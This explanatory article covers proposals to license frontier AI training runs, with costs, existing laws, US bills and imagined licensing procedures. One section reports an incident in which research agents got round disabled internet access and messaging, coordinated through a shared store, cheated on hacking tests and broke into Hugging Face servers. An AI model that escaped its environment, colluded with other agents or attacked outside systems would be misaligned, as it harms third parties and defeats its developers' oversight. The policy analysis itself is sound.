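# Licensing advanced AI before training, and the problem of countries that do not take part

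## What is a training licence, and why act before training?

A training licence is official permission that an AI developer must hold before it starts a large training run, the long computation that produces a model. Suppose a firm has rented 100,000 specialised chips, gathered its data and finished its code. Without a licensing law, it could start the run immediately. Under such a law, it would first have to send a regulator evidence that it can carry out the run safely, and wait for a decision. Meanwhile, the chips might sit idle or do smaller jobs. If the regulator refused, the firm could not lawfully build the model.

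Proposals for training licences apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Governments rarely have the power to require a licence before work begins on software, though some have it for experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens.

### What a training run is, and what it costs

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that set how strongly the simple processing units of a neural network affect one another. The weights start out random, so the model can at first do nothing useful (Smith, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, 2024). In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). In a later phase,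 called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts the training compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer runs are probably larger. To turn operations into money, Epoch AI uses a simple formula:

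Cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If we assume, for round numbers, that training achieves 40% of that peak and that a chip rents for $2 an hour, a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 350 million chip-hours and costs about $700 million. On 100,000 chips, it lasts nearly five months.

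Buying the machines costs far more than renting them for one training run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster, with a power supply of roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, at $3 billion to $5 billion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimates of $50,000 for training OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026.

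Supporters think licensing is feasible in large part because few firms can pay such sums, so a regulator would face only a handful of applicants, with very visible buildings. The same costs make developers dread delay. Epoch AI judges training runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic, so a three-month licensing decision would add at least a third to the time any worthwhile run takes.

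### What each kind of rule lets a government stop

A training licence is one of several legal tools, and they differ mostly in when they take effect.

| Rule | When it takes effect | What a government can stop with it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and reporting | Before or during training | Nothing directly. Officials learn who is training what, and where. |
| Transparency duties | Usually around release | Nothing directly. Outsiders can read a developer's safety plans and test results. |
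| Training licence | Before the run begins | The run itself, and so the creation of the model. |
| Release approval | After training, before users get the model | Sale or publication. The finished model stays on the developer's computers. |
| Liability | After harm | Nothing in advance. Courts make the developer pay, and the prospect may make it careful. |

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes another option, in which a supervisory authority sets binding standards and punishes developers who break them. It could fine a firm, name it publicly or shut it out of the market. Because these penalties come after a breach, the paper describes licensing as the more preventive choice.

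A legislature could combine these tools. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. A government could also require a licence only for release and attach conditions about how the developer had trained the model. That would punish careless training by keeping the product off the market, but it would do nothing about a model that someone had already stolen.

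Requiring approval before release is more familiar than requiring it before development. Drug companies, for instance, must test a medicine before they sell it. Anderljung and colleagues found fewer cases where permission is needed at the development stage. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it. Most people who hold certain dangerous biological agents must register with the government and accept inspections. In both cases the research itself is hazardous, even if it never leads to a product. Much of the argument over training licences is about whether developing frontier AI is hazardous in the same way.

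### Harm that comes before release

The oldest argument for acting before training is that a model can be stolen once it is trained. Training is expensive, but running a finished model is cheap, so a thief who copies the weights avoids nearly all of the cost. Anderljung and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Regulation* that this can happen before deployment, and Smith describes a hypothetical case in which a competing country steals a model from a poorly secured cluster. Neither work documents such a theft. The nearest example in *Frontier AI Regulation* is a leak in early 2023, when Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers and users posted them on public websites within a week. Because Meta had already begun to share the model, the leak is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of theft from a laboratory.

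Before a model goes on sale, the developer's staff also use it inside the firm and paid testers try it out. Some models are never sold because the developer wants them only for producing something else. A rule that takes effect at release would not cover any of these uses.

The clearest example of harm at this stage dates from July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company began reinforcement learning runs in May and June on several research models it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, it had switched off internet access and communication between agents, the copies of a model that each work on a task. The agents got round both restrictions and began leaving one another messages in a shared software store. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in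 early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests.

One of those tests was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that got stuck found a way back onto the internet and searched for the answers. In the days after 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents objected that this was unauthorised and withdrew, but others carried on. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its models the next day.

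OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement and later updates that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype, since deactivated, and that its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered the incident the first real case of an AI system escaping its developer's control, though the immediate consequences were limited.

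Release approval would not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI never planned to release it. It is harder to say whether a training licence would have prevented the attack. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages grew more common during a training run that fed into the prototype, so a licence with conditions on monitoring might have caught the problem early. The company says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the isolated test environment failed because of flaws that nobody knew about, so a regulator who read the plans in advance would have seen an environment that OpenAI had checked and believed to be sound.

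After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT service could cut that tendency more than a hundredfold. A narrower law could require safeguards like these during internal testing without giving anyone a veto over training. The incident is therefore good evidence for rules that apply inside a laboratory before release, but weaker evidence for requiring permission to start a training run.

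OpenAI imposed something close to a training licence on itself. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August while smaller runs produced more evidence that the models behave as intended. Like a licence, this required evidence before the run, but OpenAI judged the evidence itself.

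Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the move. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her view that what matters is that laboratories take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. But laboratories can withdraw voluntary commitments. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that it rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

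### The case for waiting

Critics of deciding before training point out that an untrained model is only a set of random numbers, so the regulator has nothing to test and must rely on a forecast. Even the developer would find it difficult to prove safety in advance. Anderljung and colleagues observe that particular abilities can appear quite suddenly as models grow. Supporters of licensing see this as a reason for caution before a run, but it is equally a reason to doubt that an official could predict what the run will produce.

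Harm also depends on what people do with a model. A system that writes good advertising copy can also write good propaganda, and developers can't see during development which it will be used for. Christina Montgomery of IBM made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, she argues for regulating AI "at the point of risk", where the technology meets society, with different rules for different uses. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for medicines, but before wide deployment, when there is already a model to review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the same senators that releasing imperfect models step by step is how developers and the public learn what the dangers are.

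Supporters partly answer this objection by pointing out that a regulator can inspect the developer even when it cannot inspect the model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest conditions of this kind for a development licence, such as adequate protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. An inspector can check all of these before training starts. The checks work well against theft and sloppy procedure, but much less well against the risk that a well-run laboratory trains a model with abilities nobody foresaw.

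Timing is a further worry. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself warns that premature rules could lock in poor methods, burden safety research and favour established firms over small ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. It also finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from later phases of training and from extra computation while a model is in use. A licence tied to one large initial run could miss some of that progress, which makes it hard to choose a compute threshold (the amount of training compute above which the duty applies).

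### The proposal's origins in 2023

Licensing entered mainstream American politics at the same Senate hearing, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed a government agency that would license AI projects above a given level of capability and could revoke those licences. He said he had future systems in mind and that the models of the day did not need licensing. Models would have to pass the tests he listed before deployment, so his proposal left open how much the agency would decide before training. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* replied that the idea was not "ready for prime time".

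*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. It separated deployment from development, which Altman had treated together, and described a licence to deploy as the more conventional measure and a licence to develop as a possible complement. It, too, held that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified.

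The industry's enthusiasm for licensing did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI in its race with China. By September 2026, the Hugging Face incident had given supporters of regulation a new argument. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders referred to the incident when he called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Such a pause goes well beyond licensing.

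At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin objected that an American agency might control American companies but would have no authority over what arrives from abroad. Altman agreed that an effective system would have to be global. If a country that can host frontier training stays outside the system, its developers can start training runs that a regulator elsewhere has refused to license. The licensing country may then lose its lead without preventing the dangerous model from being built.

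## How close do existing laws and bills come to licensing training?

No country is known to require official approval before a developer starts a frontier training run. The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, had no such rule in early December 2026, and neither did the European Union. Developers must notify the EU about large models, publish safety plans in California, and register chatbots in China before the public can use them, but none of these rules requires permission to train.

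Proposals in the US Congress go further. One bill would temporarily halt all advanced training, and a discussion draft would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of the others would take effect when a developer releases a model or after something has gone badly wrong. The table sorts the main measures by what a government could delay under each.

| What a government could hold up | Measure | Threshold | Authority | Sanction | Status |
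|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 FLOP | New cabinet-level agency | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison | Bill in Congress |
| Training, internal use and release | Dario Amodei's plan | Companies at or near the frontier | Government agency, with licensed outside testers | Orders blocking training or release | Essay of 30 November 2026 |
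| Growth in capability, internal use and release | SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | US Commerce Department | Civil penalties, blocked releases, emergency halts | Discussion draft of 2 December 2026 |
| Release | MONITOR Act | Advanced models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| Release | Revised FRONTIER Act | Advanced models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Orders blocking dangerous models | Rewritten version of a House bill |
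| Release | Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP, plus AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year | US federal agency | Orders blocking or withdrawing a model | Company proposal of June 2026 |
| Release to the public | China's generative AI measures | Public services that could sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Orders to correct or suspend the service | In force since August 2023 |
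| Systems already on offer, in an emergency | AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million and revenue of at least $500 million | US Homeland Security Department | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | In a House committee |
| Nothing before training | EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
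| Nothing before training | California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |

### Proposals that reach training

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) is the most drastic of the American bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models.

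Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. A company that broke the ban or the pause would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and a person could get up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

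The bill's compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP. At the chip speed and rental price assumed in the previous section, a run of that size costs about $14 million. Grok 4 used roughly 50 times as much compute. A pause at that threshold would therefore affect many more developers than the few who can afford the largest runs.

During the pause, there would be no licence to apply for. Afterwards, the requirements would depend on the new agency, whose rules are meant to cover development as well as deployment. If it decided to review models before developers trained them, the result would be a training licence. The permanent ban poses a harder problem, because a developer can't be sure before a training run whether the finished model will meet the definition. Current models already outperform people at many intellectual tasks, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how officials interpret "broad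 range".

The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to existing promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that Meta and OpenAI both said in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023 but has since weakened it.

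In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believes safe development is possible. But he wants governments to be able to stop particular training runs. As recently as June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he asked only for a power to block or deter dangerous deployments.

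Dario Amodei's November plan would apply to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, a developer would have to assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and officials could block internal training as well as releases. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes a further power to stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

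This comes close to a training licence, but it seems that a developer under Amodei's outline could start once it had done its risk assessment, unless the authorities intervened, whereas a licensing law would make it wait for the regulator's approval. The difference would shrink if officials had to read each assessment before the training run began. Capability thresholds are awkward to apply to an untrained model, so a regulator might have to rely on tests of the developer's previous model or on checks partway through the run.

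Amodei also wants the law to require a wait before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The wait would slow research on the next model, but developers would not need permission to train it.

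Anthropic is trying out a shorter version, with a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A regulator that routinely took six weeks to decide would delay every applicant by about as long.

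Critics who want stricter rules doubt that the plan would bind anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He says the major laboratories already test their models and bring in outside testers, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. In his view, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law but follows another. Casar responded to the essay by saying that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

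The SAFE AI Act is the legislative proposal closest to Amodei's plan. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and, as Targeted News Service reported, a discussion draft on 2 December. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

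The draft's most unusual provision would give powers over AI development to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so a tight enough limit on it could rule out training runs above a certain size. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

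Even so, a company that stayed within its limits would not need permission for each run. The power would also greatly expand CAISI's role. In June, FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* described an earlier House draft that would have given the office its first formal authorisation from Congress and had it write voluntary guidelines.

Hashim and colleagues regard timing as the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, the largest training runs will use about 11 times as much compute by then.

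Jacobs describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she presents the bill as a minimum that states could exceed. Maloy emphasizes that companies should show they have done the necessary preparation before a system goes into wide use, which supports checks at release more than control over training.

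### Release approval and emergency powers

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but not before training one. Independent verification organisations would carry out the checks. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime, which shows how loosely people use the word "licensing". In October, MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported Schiff's argument that voluntary restraint is hard to sustain because, without common safeguards, a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. That argument applies equally to training. A rule that applies only at release would not cover models kept in-house, like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

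The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has changed substantially since Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. The original bill would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power could have stopped a training run, but only in an emergency.

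Trahan has since rewritten the bill. The new version would still let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues find it the least prescriptive of the three main proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement and to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

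A shutdown power can be narrower still. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

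Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it would probably not have applied to that attack. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, and an unreleased model was mainly responsible.

Anthropic's framework, published in June, similarly combines a compute threshold with a financial one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to hire an independent evaluator and publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic proposes reviewing these criteria every year and eventually replacing compute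 with measures of capability, because the compute needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to keep models off the market if they carry a serious risk of catastrophe, but also warns against heavy-handed regulation. Its draft bill would therefore involve a judge in the decision through a court-order test. Two other federal proposals, the American AI Security Act and a Senate draft, also concern release or emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate draft as combining a duty of care with a power to block models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

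Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Each charter would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need approval before release. A chartered company would not need further approval before each training run. Jayapal has published only a framework, which does not define "AI company".

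None of these proposals is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. Any bill still pending when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau and colleagues put their Senate seats at 56, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto any bill that passes. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

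### American policy: voluntary on paper

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones, but they did not need its approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

His administration at first showed little interest in replacing it. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. In early June, the White House issued an executive order in which it asked developers for early access to their models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The same month, the administration used export law to halt access to two Anthropic models.

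The two actions are easier to reconcile in law than in practice. Export law lets the government require permission before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign users. Congress granted that power long before the June order, and officials can apply it to a single product. The administration could decline to create a licensing system for the whole industry and still cut off access to a model that worried it. For the company, however, the result was much like losing a release approval it had never been told to get. A developer might reasonably prefer a published test, even a strict one, to such an unpredictable order.

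In September, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord. AP describes it as voluntary, and MeriTalk reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Some later measures look less optional. For example, a White House body known as the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's release approval would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

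If they are right, the United States already has something like release approval, though no statute establishes it. It has nothing like a training licence. Officials used export law to interrupt access to models that Anthropic had finished, but Anthropic had not needed their consent to train them.

### What the EU, California and China require now

The EU comes closest to making a developer contact the authorities before training. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Large runs take months to plan, so a developer may well know this before training starts, but it doesn't have to wait for the Commission's answer before going ahead.

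After notification, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If a model proves too risky, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to impose fines. These powers depend on the developer wanting to sell in Europe, so they give the Commission little control over a model that a foreign company trains and keeps for its own use.

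American states have mostly chosen to require transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even as the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating. The leading example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, and must send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

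FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that could arise from a single incident. Under SB 53, the incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. California can therefore learn much about what happens inside a laboratory before release, but it can't order the laboratory to stop.

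UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported on recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published on 16 November. Large developers would have to meet safety and security standards throughout a model's development, and licensed independent organisations would check that they did. State officials could halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would apply in the meantime. Because the standards would apply during development, they would cover training more directly than anything now in SB 53. The legislature would have to approve them first.

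China has the strictest routine check of the three, but it comes after training. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this works as approval before public release. The measures also require lawfully obtained training data, so they affect how developers prepare a model. Much of the review concerns what a chatbot might tell its users, including on politics. The measures exempt research and internal systems that the Chinese public can't use. The government plans further AI legislation, but for now a Chinese laboratory can train a model of any size without a training licence, and if it keeps the model to itself, it doesn't have to file it under these measures.

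## How would a developer get a training licence and keep it?

No country has yet run a licensing system for AI training, so the procedures described here are proposals. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft into a detailed procedure for AI. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, outlines a shorter and in some ways harsher scheme with three licences.

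### An imaginary application

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train Grok 4. It has 100,000 chips, and the run will last nearly five months. The procedure below is mostly Salvador's, but the dates and test scores are made up.

Larkfield begins in January with informal meetings at the regulator. Its engineers describe what is new in the design, and the two sides sketch a timetable and discuss which expected abilities the company could later show to be safe. This stage ends when Larkfield reports how much compute it plans to use. The run exceeds Salvador's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so it needs a licence. The regulator could also call in a run slightly below the threshold, or a smaller one with an unusual design.

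In March, the regulator appoints a board of senior officials and independent experts in machine learning, and Larkfield submits its application. The application describes the model and its training data in full, states how many operations each phase of training will use, and explains the safety measures. Larkfield must also show that its data centres are secure enough for a model as capable as the one it expects to build.

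The most original part of the application is a set of forecasts. Larkfield has to predict how well its model will do on standard tests at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout training. It gives a range for each score and supports it with results from earlier models and with scaling laws, formulas relating a model's performance to the compute used to train it. For example, it might predict that a third of the way through training, the model will solve between 30% and 40% of a set of hacking tasks.

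The regulator uses these forecasts to decide how much protection the run needs. Larkfield pays for unnecessary security if its forecast is too high, and the regulator may pause the run later if the forecast is too low. Salvador expects these consequences to encourage accurate forecasts, though a company racing its competitors may risk a pause in the autumn to avoid a definite delay in the spring.

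The board can inspect the sites, demand more information and bring in consultants. If the evidence is satisfactory, the regulator issues an authorisation that fixes the schedule, the total compute, the data centres and the safety measures. If a slow decision left the chips idle for 60 days, it would cost Larkfield $288 million at $2 per chip-hour, about two-fifths of the cost of the run. Developers therefore have good reason to start talking to the regulator months in advance.

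Larkfield starts the run in June. Inspectors visit from time to time, and the company tests the checkpoints and reports the results. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, from the Cambridge research programme AI:FAR, would also have outside evaluators test the checkpoints.

A third of the way through training, the model solves 55% of the hacking tasks. Larkfield has to revise its later forecasts. It doesn't have to explain why its forecast was wrong, because developers often can't, but it can win back the board's confidence if its new forecasts prove right. If the new forecasts point to a much more capable model than the board expected, Larkfield has to tighten security. The board can also stop the run. Salvador gives the example of a model that matches the best in the world after a third of its training and will probably improve a great deal more. The board could order a pause, too, if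 what it has learned since licensing the run would have led it to refuse the licence.

Each day of a pause would cost Larkfield $4.8 million in chip rental, so the board would face heavy pressure to keep it short. AI:FAR proposes a stop rule that leaves less to negotiation. When a model shows troubling behaviour, its developer stops, reports to the national regulator and publishes a warning, and research into the behaviour follows.

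Then Larkfield's engineers decide they want more reinforcement learning than they had planned. The authorisation specifies the compute and the schedule, so they would presumably need the board's agreement. Training teams change their plans often, so a workable law would have to define which changes need approval. Salvador is clearer about changes after training. A developer that adjusts a finished model to fix a problem has to repeat a representative sample of the tests.

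Larkfield would need separate approval, beyond its training licence, to release the model. During the training run, the regulator and the company list the requirements for release and plan how to test each one. After the run, the company carries out the tests, and the regulator repeats some of them with full access to the model. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating where and how Larkfield may use it. Any other use is illegal, including use inside the company.

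After release, the regulator can fine Larkfield, or suspend or revoke its certification. ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, would let national regulators shut down training runs or whole projects and revoke licences permanently. If a regulator revoked Larkfield's licence halfway through a run, it would have to decide what to do with the partly trained model still on Larkfield's computers. Neither scheme describes how a developer could appeal.

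### How the two schemes differ

| | *Certified Safe* | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a training licence | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Other permissions | Release approval for each model | An application licence for products built on a licensed model |
| Data centres | The regulator checks security for each run, or certifies a site in advance | Operators above 10^17 FLOP per second need a licence, and must track hardware and identify customers |
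| Who decides | A board for each project | An agency run by commissioners from both parties, with a separate board that can order shutdowns |
| Fixed prohibitions | None; the requirements depend on the model | Superintelligence, AI that improves AI, escape from a set environment, and any system without a robust safety case |

ControlAI's compute licence would cover even small sites. About 100 H100 chips reach 10^17 operations per second at peak speed. At 40% of that speed, they would need eight years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. The licence would therefore be most useful for catching a developer that spread one large run over many sites.

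The prohibitions matter more than the thresholds. Salvador's scheme would in principle let a developer train any model if it offers good enough evidence, but ControlAI would forbid some models whatever the evidence. Its rule that AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks could block Larkfield's run based on the company's own forecasts, which would give Larkfield a reason to understate them. Its ban on AI that improves AI would also force laboratories to change how they work, because they already use their models in research on the next ones.

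ControlAI is more lenient towards companies that build on a licensed model. They would get automatic approval for a product that was substantially similar to a licensed one and not significantly more capable. ControlAI's version of the proposal for other countries keeps the same thresholds and would require applicants for a training licence to match the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

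### Lessons from medicines and nuclear plants

People who propose licensing often compare it to the work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this kind of system "approval regulation", in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may continue. They argue that the tests and the veto reinforce each other. The firm tests more because the regulator wants more proof than the firm would want for itself. Most of a drug company's profits come from its newest products, so it has good reason to avoid antagonizing an agency whose approval it will soon need again.

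But drug approval depends on conditions that AI meets only partly. A drug is a particular molecule, so officials know what they are approving. An AI developer, however, can retrain a model after approval or connect it to new tools, and it is hard to say when the result becomes a different product. Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have statistical methods for estimating how likely it is. With frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell find "deep ambiguity" about the possible harms, so nobody can reliably estimate how likely those harms are. Harm from AI may also spread from one place to another, and several companies may share in building, adapting and running a single system.

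Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best when an industry has few firms, because the regulator can keep track of them. AI meets this condition, so an AI regulator would have an easier job than the FDA in this respect.

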